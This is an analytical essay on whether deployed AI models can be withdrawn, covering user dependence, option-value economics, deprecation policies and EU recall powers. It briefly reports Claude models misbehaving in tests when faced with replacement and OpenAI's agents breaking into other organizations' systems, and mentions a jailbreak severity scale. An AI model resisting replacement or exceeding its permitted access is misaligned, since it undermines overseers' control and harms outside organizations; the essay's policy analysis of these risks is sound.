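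A deployment can be easy to stop and still have effects that nobody can undo. A chatbot online for one day could persuade someone to stop taking essential medication, and that person could die. A model that writes accurate summaries for every government office in a country would be very hard to withdraw, but if it were harmless, there would be nothing to undo. Dependence on a model is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the model does, but dependence determines how long the harm can continue after someone notices it. This matters most when the effects are serious and permanent.

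### Four questions to ask about a deployment

The skeptic is right that high cost alone doesn't make a deployment irreversible. But a single cost figure also leaves out things that a decision-maker needs to know. Instead of arguing over the word, a developer or government could answer four questions:

1. **How long would withdrawal take?** The answer should include one figure for a planned retirement and another for an emergency, along with how long it might take to notice that something is wrong.
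2. **What would it cost, and whom?** It helps to separate the loss of a useful tool from the cost of being worse off than before people adopted it. A small total can hide a heavy loss for a few.
3. **Who could block it?** This covers anyone who could refuse, overrule or seriously delay the decision, including managers at the developer itself, and what it would take to change their minds.
4. **What would stay changed afterward?** This includes harm the model has already done and anything that its removal would destroy, even if access later returned.

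Croy raises a problem with this kind of exercise. Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, because they can't predict what the mistakes will be. But if they can't predict the mistakes, they can't estimate the cost of correcting them either. In 1908, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. A developer releasing a new kind of model is in a similar position, because it doesn't know what customers will build with the model or who will fall in love with it.

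Croy also gives part of the answer by pointing out that few technologies are completely new. The effects of an electric car were much easier to foresee in 1990 than the effects of the first cars had been. A company releasing its tenth chatbot can look at what happened when it retired the others. Its answers will still be rough at first, but they should improve as people use the model, provided that someone revisits the questions.

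Neither of the two longest withdrawals was practically irreversible by this test. Removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT took 190 days from the first attempt and hurt a small group of attached users the most. They delayed the removal but could not block it, and some lost a companion that no newer model replaces. The Pentagon took about seven months to give up Claude for most or all of its work. The change took up staff time, the Pentagon lost custom-built tools, and Anthropic lost much of its business. Reluctant staff could slow the change but not stop it, and the military afterward relied on AI from other suppliers.

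## How should dependence count in a precautionary decision?

A developer releasing a model doesn't know whether it has a serious defect, but knows that withdrawing it would be harder after a million people had built their work around it than after a thousand had. The developer can take this into account when deciding how widely to deploy the model, whether or not the deployment is called irreversible. Economists studying roads and wild land worked out how to do this in the 1970s.

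### The value of waiting for news

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the argument in 1974 using the example of a government deciding whether to develop a piece of wilderness. The government can develop the land now or later, but it can't turn developed land back into wilderness, and it expects to learn more about what the wilderness is worth.

Suppose, with invented figures, that developing a valley would earn 5 in the first period. In the second, it would earn another 20 if the wilderness turns out to matter little, or lose 16 if it matters a lot. These outcomes are equally likely, so the second period is worth 2 on average. A planner who considers only averages would develop now, for an expected 7, rather than later, for 2. But if the planner expects to learn before the second period how much the wilderness matters, they can wait and develop only if it matters little. Waiting is then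 worth half of 20, or 10, so it is better than developing now even though it gives up the first 5.

The first planner thought waiting was worth 2 when it was worth 10. The missing 8 is the option value, which Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call "quasi-option value". Developing at once therefore makes sense only if the first period earns more than 8, whereas the first planner would have gone ahead for anything above zero. Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversible projects should not go ahead. If the first period earned 9, for example, the government should develop immediately.

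Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion about a planned ring road through public forests around Paris. Planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

The argument doesn't require strict irreversibility. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) point out in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that it also applies to a firm that can get rid of its equipment later at a cost. Similarly, the developer of a closed model can withdraw it, but somebody will bear the cost.

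### When the argument fails

According to OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis, waiting has option value only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is hard to undo, and there is a chance to learn more. If no new information is coming, waiting only postpones the benefits.

Even when all three are present, expecting to learn more doesn't always favor caution. Arrow, Fisher and Henry considered all-or-nothing choices, or benefits that grow in proportion to the size of the project. If a planner can choose any size and each addition is worth less than the last, expecting to learn more can favor either a smaller or a larger project.

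Larry Epstein published a test for such cases in 1980. Let J(x, π) be the best result the planner can expect in the second period, given a first-period project of size x and updated beliefs π about the danger. The test uses ∂J/∂x, the later gain or loss from having made the project slightly bigger. If a graph of ∂J/∂x against the planner's beliefs curves downward, better information should lead the planner to start smaller, and if it curves upward, to start bigger. Better information pushes beliefs toward the extremes, and on a downward curve the average of ∂J/∂x at two extreme beliefs is lower than its value at the belief midway between them.

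Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied how the prospect of better information affects consumption when harm builds up with use, as with a toxic substance. They found two opposing effects. People who expect better information can expect to handle the future better, so they worry less about it and consume more now. But their future exposure also becomes more variable, because it will depend on what they learn, and this gives careful people a reason to consume less now.

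For small risks, and for risks with only two possible outcomes, the second effect outweighs the first if P > 2A. Here v is the value people get from consumption, A = −v″/v′ measures how much they dislike risk, and P = −v‴/v″ measures how much they save to guard against it. In a common special case, the condition holds only if relative risk aversion is below 1. Published estimates of it range from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may or may not hold.

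In one of their simulations, with relative risk aversion of 0.5, better information cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when people could not remove the substance faster than it decayed. With relative risk aversion of 2 and no such limit, better information raised consumption.

Narain and colleagues reply that these conditions are sufficient for caution but not necessary. Both sides may be right, because a particular piece of news can favor caution even when no rule covers all possible news. But according to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the argument for caution fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

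Dependence can build up like a toxic substance, since this year's new users add to the losses from withdrawing the system next year. A developer therefore can't assume that the prospect of better information always favors a smaller release. It has to calculate which size is better, which is fairly simple when there are only two sizes and every gain and loss can be expressed in money.

### A worked example

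Suppose a developer can deploy a model widely or to a limited group. In the first period, wide deployment brings a benefit of 10 and limited deployment brings 4 (all figures in this example are invented). If no defect appears, the benefit in the second period is 10 either way, because the developer can expand a limited deployment.

A defect appears with probability p at the end of the first period. The developer can then keep the defective model running, which causes a loss of 60, or withdraw it. Withdrawal causes a loss of 40 after wide deployment, because many people depend on the model, but only 5 after limited deployment. Withdrawing causes the smaller loss in both cases.

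| | No defect | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Wide deployment | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 − 40 = −30 |
| Limited deployment | 4 + 10 = 14 | 4 − 5 = −1 |

On average, wide deployment is worth 20(1 − p) − 30p, or 20 − 50p. Limited deployment is worth 14(1 − p) − p, or 14 − 15p. Limiting deployment gives up 6 in the first period but reduces the loss from withdrawal by 35 if there is a defect, so it is the better choice when p is more than 6/35, or about 0.17.

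A planner who assumes that withdrawal causes no losses would value wide deployment at 20 − 10p and limited deployment at 14 − 10p, where p is the probability of a defect. Wide deployment would then appear better by 6 whatever the value of p. If p is 0.3, this planner chooses wide deployment, which is worth 5 once withdrawal losses are counted, over limited deployment, which is worth 9.5.

Suppose that users depend on the model so heavily that withdrawing it after wide deployment would cause a loss of 80. The developer would keep the defective model instead, because that causes a loss of only 60. Wide deployment is then worth 20 − 70p, and the threshold falls to about 0.11. Deeper dependence strengthens the case for starting small, even though the loss of 80 never occurs. If no past withdrawal has caused a large loss, the reason could therefore be that withdrawal causes little loss, or that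 it would cause so much that nobody tries it.

Limited deployment may also miss defects. Suppose withdrawal costs 40 again, but limited deployment reveals only half of all defects. The rest surface after the developer expands deployment and cost 40 each. A defect then costs 22.5 on average, limited deployment is worth 14 − 32.5p, and the threshold rises to about 0.34. Starting small is less attractive because it gives up the same 6 but prevents only half as many expensive withdrawals.

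All these thresholds follow from one formula. Limited deployment is better when

p > G / (s × (W − L))

G is the first-period benefit that the developer gives up by starting small, and s is the share of defects that a limited deployment would reveal. W and L are the losses from a defect after wide and limited deployment, assuming the developer chooses the response with the smaller loss. Dependence affects the decision through the difference between W and L. If limited deployment revealed fewer than about 17% of defects, it would never be better than wide deployment in this example.

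The value of s depends on the type of defect. A few hundred programmers might find a security flaw within days, whereas emotional reliance takes months to form, so a short trial of GPT-4o could easily have missed it.

### When only use reveals the harm

The example assumes that a developer learns something from a limited deployment. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives whether or not a project goes ahead from information that only the project can provide. Biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down, but an oil company has to drill to find out how much oil there is. When only the project can provide the information, irreversibility favors waiting less clearly, because a planner who waits doesn't learn it.

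Recent economic models of AI reach different conclusions partly because they make different assumptions about learning and reversibility. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that people learn about the danger over time, regardless of how much AI they use, and that some industries can't return to their old technology after a disaster. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to adopt AI slowly at first and speed up as the danger comes to seem less likely.

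In one of their examples, there is a 20% chance that AI has disastrous uses, and half the industries using it would be unable to switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years. It should take almost 60 if AI improves faster, because the model assumes a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster. These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts. They depend heavily on the assumption that people can learn about AI's dangers without using more of it.

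Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that the chance of discovering a harm rises with use. If adoption is reversible, this favors adopting AI faster. Suppose there are two periods, without discounting, and full use brings a benefit of 10 per period but does 30 of damage per period if AI is harmful. A single period of use does more harm than good on average once the probability that AI is harmful exceeds one-third. But full use in the first period would reveal the harm in time to stop before the second, so it is worthwhile as long as the probability is below one-half.

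If adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning from use makes an optimistic planner more cautious and a pessimistic one less cautious. With the same figures and a 30% chance of harm, a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI fully, but one who could learn from use should adopt about 58% at first. With a 35% chance of harm, the planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt no AI, but the one who could learn should adopt about 46% to find out more.

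The right assumption for AI models depends on the harm. Developers can find many security flaws in a laboratory, but they can't easily learn there how students' habits will change over several years. Gans makes a similar point about education. But learning from use may not require wide use. In Gans's model, ten percentage points of extra adoption always add the same amount to the chance of detecting a harm, whereas Fisher and Hanemann stress that a little development may reveal most of what there is to know. If 5% of users would reveal nearly everything, the developer should start with 5% and watch them long enough to learn it. Project Syndicate's 2024 essay *The Right Way to Regulate AI* similarly favors small experiments over a pause in development.

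A developer's findings can also go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies when to pause AI development for safety research, and allows for knowledge losing value as models improve. The share that remains useful after a capability gain of ΔF is e^(−dΔF), where d sets how quickly knowledge loses value. If d is about 0.69, half remains useful after a gain of one unit. A two-year trial of a chatbot may therefore be of little use if a very different model replaces the chatbot after one year. But waiting to study the later model leaves people exposed to the risks of the earlier one.

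### What different decision rules recommend

The calculations so far have used expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. Precautionary rules can give different answers to the same problem. They also add a third option, not deploying the model at all, which is worth 0 in the worked example.

The Rio Declaration contains a weak version of the precautionary principle, under which a developer can't refuse a cost-effective measure merely because nobody has proved that the model is defective. The declaration doesn't define "cost-effective". If the term means that the expected savings must exceed the cost, the weak principle leads to limited deployment at the same threshold as expected value, 0.17. In practice, the principle stops people from treating an unknown p as zero.

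The strong version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the proponent of a potentially harmful activity, as in the Wingspread declaration, which the University of Texas website Ethics Unwrapped cites. In the example, the developer could not deploy the model widely until it had shown that the model was safe enough. A strict reading would also rule out limited deployment, so the developer could never gather the evidence that only use can provide. A more workable reading would treat limited deployment as part of the proof.

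A worst-case rule compares only the worst outcome of each option. These are −30 for wide deployment, −1 for limited deployment and 0 for no deployment, so under the rule the best choice is not to deploy. That choice gives up a likely gain of 14 to avoid a possible loss of 1, even if the chance of a defect is one in a million.

| Rule | Defect probability of 5% | Defect probability of 30% | Probability unknown |
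|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Wide | Limited | Needs at least a rough estimate |
| Weak precautionary principle | Wide | Limited | Limited, if giving up 6 is affordable |
| Strong precautionary principle | Not wide until the developer shows the model is safe | Same | Same |
| Worst-case rule | No deployment | No deployment | No deployment |

Small changes can reverse the worst-case rule's recommendation. If the loss from withdrawal after limited deployment were 3 instead of 5, the worst outcome of limited deployment would be a net gain of 1, and the rule would recommend it. The rule's recommendation also depends on treating no deployment as harmless. If keeping the model out of hospitals could lead to deaths, not deploying might have the worst possible outcome of all the options.

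One weakness of expected value is that nobody may know p. Suppose one expert puts it at 5% and another at 30%, and the developer has no reason to trust either more. The average is 17.5%, which barely favors limited deployment. A developer who dislikes not knowing the odds would give more weight to the higher estimate and choose limited deployment with more confidence. In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich list this dislike, called ambiguity aversion, as one of three economic grounds for precaution. They also warn that people can use the principle to serve their own interests, such as keeping out foreign competitors.

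For most deployments, the best of these rules is expected value with a range of probabilities that reflects the actual uncertainty, because it can count both the benefits of the system and the harm of withdrawing it. The weak principle is a useful safeguard against ignoring a danger that nobody has measured. The strong principle makes more sense when the possible damage is catastrophic and the developer can test for it without deploying. The worst-case rule depends too much on what people include in the worst case.

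### Is dependence just a sign that the model is useful?

People depend on a model partly because it helps them, so a rule that counts all dependence against deployment could penalize a model for being useful.

The worked example avoids double counting only if the withdrawal cost excludes the benefits that end when the model is withdrawn. The example already leaves out the second-period benefit of 10 when there is a defect, so including that 10 in the withdrawal cost would count the loss twice. If an analyst had included it in the cost of 40, the correct cost would be 30 and the correct threshold would be 0.24 instead of 0.17. The analyst would be too cautious whenever the chance of a defect was between 0.17 and 0.24.

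As in the example of the accountant who fell out of practice, W should include only losses that leave people worse off than if they had never had the model.

Usefulness also favors wide deployment because it raises G. If the model were twice as useful in the first period, starting small would give up 12 instead of 6, and the threshold would double to about 0.34. Wide deployment can therefore be justified for a very useful model even though people will depend on it. The objection is a good reason to measure dependence carefully, but it doesn't justify ignoring it.

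### What caution gives up

Withholding a model can also do permanent harm. A patient might die because a hospital was not allowed to use a diagnostic tool that would have caught the disease. According to Ethics Unwrapped, Sunstein calls the precautionary principle "incoherent" because governments that follow it guard against harm from a new technology but overlook the harm done by restricting it.

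Caution can also have lasting effects on inventors. Gans cites a study in which patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of manufacturers' liability. The OECD notes that both the benefits a policy protects and the cost of the policy can be irreversible. For example, a regulator may persuade hospitals to buy expensive older equipment that they can't resell if the AI turns out to be safe.

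This objection decisively rules out counting irreversible losses on one side only, but it doesn't defeat the option-value argument, which can count them on both sides. If starting small caused permanent losses worth another 4, G would rise from 6 to 10 and the threshold from 0.17 to about 0.29.

Still, a developer that starts small can usually expand the next month, whereas one that starts wide may need many months to withdraw. Delay closes off fewer options than dependence does if the people who wait can catch up later, but more if they can't, as with the patient. Someone arguing for caution therefore has to say who will go without the model and for how long.

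### Losing users to a less careful rival

If a developer limits its model, people may switch to a competitor's. They could end up just as dependent, but on a model that is more likely to be defective.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of a defect, and its expected benefit to society is 10 if deployed widely and 11 if deployed on a limited scale. Without competition, the developer should start small. But a rival might then take over the whole market with a model that has a 30% chance of a defect, reducing the expected benefit to 5. If the chance of this is more than one in six, the developer does more good by deploying widely.

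The argument fails if the rival's model is no more dangerous. With the same 20% chance of a defect, the rival's wide deployment would also be worth 10, and society would lose nothing if the careful developer started small. The argument also fails if few users leave. The developer would need evidence on both points, and it has an interest in believing that its competitors are reckless. Every developer can make the same argument about the others, so all of them could end up deploying widely.

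*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) addresses a similar problem for models with published weights. Its calculation subtracts the yearly loss from delay and the harm that accumulates before release, and accounts for people obtaining a substitute in the meantime. Closed models need the same treatment, because judging a delay requires knowing what people will use instead.

A government can answer this objection better than a single company can, because if it limits every supplier in its market, careful developers don't lose users to careless ones at home, though some users may still turn to foreign services. It is also harder for a company to justify wide deployment by pointing to rivals when its models and theirs share the same defect.

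### Why a developer may deploy too widely

The worked example counts costs and benefits for everyone, but a developer mainly counts its own. Suppose the developer receives all the benefits in the example and bears a quarter of the withdrawal costs, while users bear the rest. Withdrawal then costs the developer 10 after wide deployment and 1.25 after limited deployment. The developer will therefore deploy widely unless the chance of a defect is above about 0.69, whereas the threshold is 0.17 when everyone's costs and benefits are counted.

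The developer's threshold would match society's if the developer also received only a quarter of the benefits. Informed customers can also make the developer pay indirectly. For example, a bank that expects replacing a model to be expensive may demand a lower price or a long notice period. People who use a chatbot for free have much less bargaining power, and bystanders harmed by a defective model have none. Gollier and Treich (2003) conclude that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy.

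The developer may also keep a defective model running for too long. Suppose society loses 60 if the model is kept and 40 if it is withdrawn. If the developer bears only a tenth of the harm from keeping the model, it loses 6 by keeping it. If withdrawing the model would lose the developer 10, it will keep the model, even though withdrawal is better for society.

Users' dependence can protect the developer even from a regulator that counts everyone's costs. The regulator orders the defective model withdrawn when withdrawal costs 40, but leaves it in service when withdrawal costs 80, and the developer then keeps its revenue. A developer can therefore profit from making its model hard to remove, for example by storing customers' files in a format that rivals' software can't read.

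Features that users like, such as memory of past chats, can create dependence even if no one plans it. Once a model is widely used, its reach also becomes an argument against restricting it. Anthropic made such an argument when the government ordered the suspension of Fable 5. Anthropic may have been right about the order, but a company with a dangerous model could make the same argument.

Acemoglu and Lensman propose charging developers for the costs they leave to others through a tax on each industry's use of the new technology. The tax rises with the chance of a disaster, the chance that the industry could not switch back, and the share of the damage that firms would not bear themselves.

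If the developer in the example were charged for users' cost of 30 when it withdrew a widely deployed model, it would have another reason not to withdraw it. Charging the expected amount, 30p, at deployment avoids this problem. The charge for limited deployment would be only 3.75p, and the developer's threshold would fall back to 0.17. But the regulator would have to estimate p and the withdrawal costs, and the developer knows more about both and has reason to understate them.

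A regulator that can't set a separate tax for each industry could instead keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until people know more. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox and find that it can work better than letting firms decide for themselves.

### How much weight to give dependence

Dependence should count heavily when withdrawal would be much harder after wide deployment than after limited deployment, a serious defect is reasonably likely, and a limited deployment would probably reveal it. Hospital software that replaces trained staff could meet all three conditions. Hospitals would need months or years to rebuild their trained staff, while a trial in a few of them might reveal the defect. A companion app for lonely teenagers could also meet the conditions, though the trial would have to last long enough for attachments to form.

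Dependence should count for little when users can easily go back to what they had before. Users of a new version of a coding assistant can usually do this if the old version stays available. So can a firm that has designed its software to let it swap models cheaply.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) analyzes this choice from the customer's side. Suppose an AI system would earn a firm 10 this year, and a system built on next year's models would earn 26 next year. The setup cost is the same either way. If the firm installs a system now and can't upgrade it, it earns 20 over two years, so it should wait and earn 26. If the installed system captures half of the improvement, it earns 10 and then 18, for a total of 28, so installing now is better. A trial is better than waiting only if what the firm learns is worth more than the trial costs. Tewari works for a venture capital firm, which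 doesn't affect the model's logic, but the model has not been tested on real companies.

Dependence should also weigh lightly when starting small would teach the developer little, or when people urgently need the model and have nothing else.

Dependence sometimes should not count at all. If losing the model would leave users no worse off than before they had it, dependence adds no further loss. If people already depend just as much on a similar model, a new one may not make such models any harder to give up. If nothing the developer could learn would lead it to withdraw the model, keeping withdrawal easy has no option value. And if the feared harm would be complete within minutes, as when a model helps someone release a pathogen, the developer should worry about the harm itself, because even an easy withdrawal would come too late.

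Dependence on AI in general is the hardest kind to weigh. One more chatbot or office assistant adds very little to it, so each developer can reasonably ignore it when deciding whether to deploy a product. But thousands of such decisions could together leave a country unable to manage without AI. Only someone who looks at all the deployments together, such as a government, can decide whether that risk is worth taking.

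## What would keep a deployed model withdrawable?

The loss from withdrawing a model depends partly on how well people have prepared. A bank that has tested a second model can stop using the first in an afternoon, while an unprepared bank may need months. Developers, customers and governments can all prepare, but most available measures help only with dependence on one version or one supplier.

### Staged release and a cap on critical uses

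In a staged release, the developer opens a model to more people gradually and pauses if something goes wrong. Developers already do this to prevent misuse. Anthropic, for example, gave the less restricted Mythos 5 only to a small group of security partners. To limit dependence, the developer would instead need to check, before adding users, how long the existing ones would need to leave and how many would have nothing to go back to.

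A cap on how many critical services may use a model without a working fallback would go further. Suppose ten hospitals in a region want the same model to decide which emergency patients to see first. If all ten rely on it and it has to be switched off, all their emergency departments slow down at once. If only three may use it without a working fallback, the other seven can take some of those three hospitals' patients. The three would still depend on the model, but the region could do without it.

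Under a cap, seven hospitals would have to wait for a useful tool or pay for a fallback. A cap is also hard to enforce, because developers often don't know what their customers' software is for. If the cap covered only one company's model, the seven hospitals could buy a rival's. To limit dependence on AI in general, a government or a health regulator would have to set the cap for all suppliers.

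No major developer appears to have such a cap. OpenAI comes closest, advising customers not to use preview models for business-critical work unless they can move at short notice.

### End dates and notice

Customers who know at launch when a model will be retired can decide how much to build on it. Microsoft, which hosts models for business customers, sets a retirement date 18 months after launch and publishes it in a form that software can read. After 12 months it deprecates the model and keeps it open only to existing customers, so the number of firms that depend on the model should stop growing six months before it retires. Microsoft also promises that the old model and its replacement will overlap.

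Anthropic publishes the earliest date it might retire each active model, usually a year after release. Customers can count on the model until then, but afterward they may get only 60 days' notice. OpenAI gives a retirement date when it announces the retirement. In June 2026 someone on OpenAI's developer forum asked it to add these dates to its API. By November customers' software could look them up, so firms no longer have to rely on someone reading an email announcement.

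Advance notice works best for people who will accept the replacement. Wu cites research on ordinary software that recommends warning developers before removing an interface and telling them what to use instead. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this. But one customer on OpenAI's forum asked the company to keep GPT-4.1 until there is "a Genuine Behavioral Replacement", and more time would not satisfy that customer if no such model exists.

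Notice also does little to reduce dependence on the supplier, since many customers will use the time to move to the same company's next model. The developer pays to keep the old model running in the meantime.

### Preserved weights and limited access

A developer that keeps a model's weights can bring the model back, so it can more easily withdraw the model when harm is suspected but not yet proved.

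In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic pledged to preserve model weights, including those of models in significant internal use. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences the model expressed, without promising to act on them. Its reasons included the loss to users who value a particular model and tests in which Claude models misbehaved when faced with replacement.

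In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi praised these steps as going beyond anything at other AI labs, but wrote that much remained to be done to preserve access. Stored weights don't help someone who misses a model, and they may be lost if the company fails.

Anthropic has since gone further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its app and to developers who request it. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to grant developers access liberally. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were fond of it, and made no promise to do the same for other models.

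Anthropic says the cost of offering models rises roughly in proportion to their number. In October 2026, its deprecation page listed 17 models in service and 19 retired, so keeping all of them in service would have more than doubled the number it had to run.

OpenAI has made no comparable public promise about weights, and people campaigning for GPT-4o were still asking for one in July 2026. It does offer some customers more time. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes how organizations can turn on older models for "a limited transition period", and some developers can pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. Neither option helps an individual who is attached to a model in the app.

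### Portable prompts, memory and data

OpenAI is closing its services for storing prompts and running tests, which pushes customers to make both portable. It tells them to move the prompts into their own code and run the tests with Promptfoo, a separate tool. Customers have to do some extra engineering and keep the stored conversations secure.

Engels argued in a 2016 study, cited by Wu, that people who can't take their data with them lose bargaining power when a service raises its price or changes. For a chatbot user, the data would include past chats and whatever the chatbot's memory feature has stored. EU data protection law entitles people to a machine-readable copy of personal data they have provided. That should cover what someone typed but less clearly covers notes the software made about them. Even a copy of both would not reproduce the old model's way of responding.

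Businesses in the EU may also have rights under the Data Act, whose switching rules have applied since September 2025. These rules cover "data processing services", a category that includes much of cloud computing. A provider can require no more than two months' notice before a customer starts to switch. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching.

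The Data Act's definition describes on-demand access over a network to shared, scalable computing resources. It doesn't mention AI models, but it fits a model behind an API fairly well, so the switching rules probably reach model services, though no court appears to have decided the question. Even if they do, customers can't demand data that would expose the provider's trade secrets, so a firm that paid for fine-tuning could probably take its training examples but not the tuned weights. The Data Act also helps only customers who want to leave, since it doesn't oblige a supplier to keep a model running for those who want to stay.

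### A second supplier and practice at switching

A second supplier protects a customer against being stuck with an inferior model as well as against a sudden withdrawal. The Pentagon's Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute with Anthropic, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals.

A backup model is worth paying for if it costs less than the expected loss from an abrupt withdrawal. Suppose a retailer would pay $40,000 a year to keep a second model connected and tested, and would lose $400,000 if its only model disappeared overnight. The backup pays for itself only if the chance of that loss is above 10% a year. Many retailers could reasonably decide against it. A hospital has more to lose. Firms that already use several models to save money get part of the protection for free.

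A backup that nobody has tried may not work. Software companies sometimes deliberately switch off parts of their own systems to see what breaks, and GitHub has used "brownouts", short planned outages that warn developers before it permanently removes a feature. A firm could do the same with its AI model, first for an hour and later for a day, and record which tasks stopped and how long recovery took. The main drawback is the disruption. No AI developer appears to hold such drills with its customers before retiring a model.

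Developers have some experience of withdrawing models without having planned to. Anthropic received the order against Fable 5 at 5:21 pm and announced the same day that it was disabling the model. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that some US lawmakers want developers to have a "kill switch" for severe risks. Such a law would ensure that a developer could stop its model, but it would not ensure that a hospital relying on the model could cope without it.

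The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, already requires financial firms to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. They must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. They must also identify alternatives and be able to move the service to another supplier or bring it in-house without disrupting their business. Their contracts must provide for a transition period during which the old supplier keeps providing the service.

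DORA covers digital services in general, so a bank that used a hosted model to detect fraud would almost certainly need an exit plan for it. But a contract can't keep a model running if a government orders the supplier to stop. A bank could also meet the requirement by naming another AI company as its alternative, even if none of the bank's staff could do the work by hand.

### Keeping the skill to work without AI

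An organization that wants to be able to stop using AI altogether needs people who can still do the work without it. Other professions have had to relearn the need to maintain such skills. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automation could weaken their skills. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, about a decade after dropping them.

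The clinic in the earlier example could have each of its ten doctors write notes by hand one day a month, which would add 20 hours of work a month. This would keep its templates in use and show whether its newer doctors could work without the software. If the software went away, the clinic would still lose 20 hours every day, but with this practice it could keep running.

Competition discourages this measure, because a clinic that pays for practice has higher costs than one that doesn't, and it may never need the skill. Where a failure would harm the public, a regulator may have to require everyone to practice, as aviation regulators do with emergency training. There seems to be no such general rule for work that people have handed to language models.

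### The European Commission's power to recall a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission may ask a provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", according to its *Article 93* page. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

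The AI Act defines "withdraw" and "recall" for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawing a system means stopping further supply, while recalling it also means taking it away from people who already have it. The developer of a closed model could withdraw it by refusing requests from new customers, or recall it by refusing requests from everyone.

Before the Commission issues an order, its AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, Article 93 lets the Commission make them binding and close the matter.

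By early December 2026, the Commission had not publicly used its power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its first formal step was to request information from providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned security and how providers monitor models after release. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

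On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organizations' systems, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

The AI Act does little for users who depend on a model. Its procedural safeguards protect the provider, according to a recital reproduced in Springlex (2024), an unofficial copy of the law. Under the product rules the recital refers to, the provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, unless the matter is too urgent. Companies that build on a model can complain if its provider breaks the rules, but they have no corresponding right to a hearing before the Commission withdraws the model.

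The Commission may act only where doing so is "necessary and appropriate", so it could consider users' losses. But the law sets no notice period for users, no exemption for critical services and no compensation. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a fine.

### Notice against speed

Users stay exposed to a defect during the notice period before a model is withdrawn, so the best length for that period depends on how much harm the model does each day and how quickly switching becomes easier.

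Suppose customers would lose $40 million if a defective model were withdrawn overnight, $10 million with 60 days' notice and $6 million with 180. Giving 60 days' notice instead of none saves $30 million, so it is worthwhile if the defect does less than $500,000 of harm a day. Extending the notice to 180 days saves only another $4 million and keeps the model in use for another 120 days, so it is worthwhile only if the harm is below about $33,000 a day.

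Like OpenAI, Microsoft can give shorter notice in urgent cases, in what it calls an "emergency retirement." In August 2026 OpenAI still promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases, but by November it had removed that sentence from its policy. Anthropic's page mentions no exception to its 60 days' notice, though the suspension of Fable 5 showed that a government order can override it.

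A developer can often withdraw different functions at different speeds. It might block a dangerous function the same day and give notice before withdrawing the rest. The filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 is selective in this way.

Agreeing in advance on what counts as urgent also helps. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft severity scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. In the draft, severity depends on how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how much work it takes and how easy it is to find. For the most severe class, Anthropic says it will begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. The scale covers only misuse, so it wouldn't help a developer decide how quickly to withdraw a model that gave bad medical advice or encouraged emotional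 dependence.

### Where other measures get in each other's way

Keeping a retired model available is kind to users who are attached to it, but can leave a hazardous model running for the people it harms most. The decision should therefore depend on why the model was retired. Anthropic retired Opus 3 because old models are expensive to run, and at release had considered it the company's most aligned model, so leaving it available seems fairly safe. The case for keeping GPT-4o was weaker, since tests suggested that later models handled people in crisis better. Restricting access to a small group lowers the total harm, but not the risk to each person in the group.

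A second supplier can make a firm feel safe enough to get rid of its manual fallback, which is a problem if both suppliers fail together. Suppose each has a 2% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail that year is 0.04%. Adding a 1% chance of an event that disables both, such as a shared defect or a government order against all such models, raises the total to slightly over 1%, about 26 times as high.

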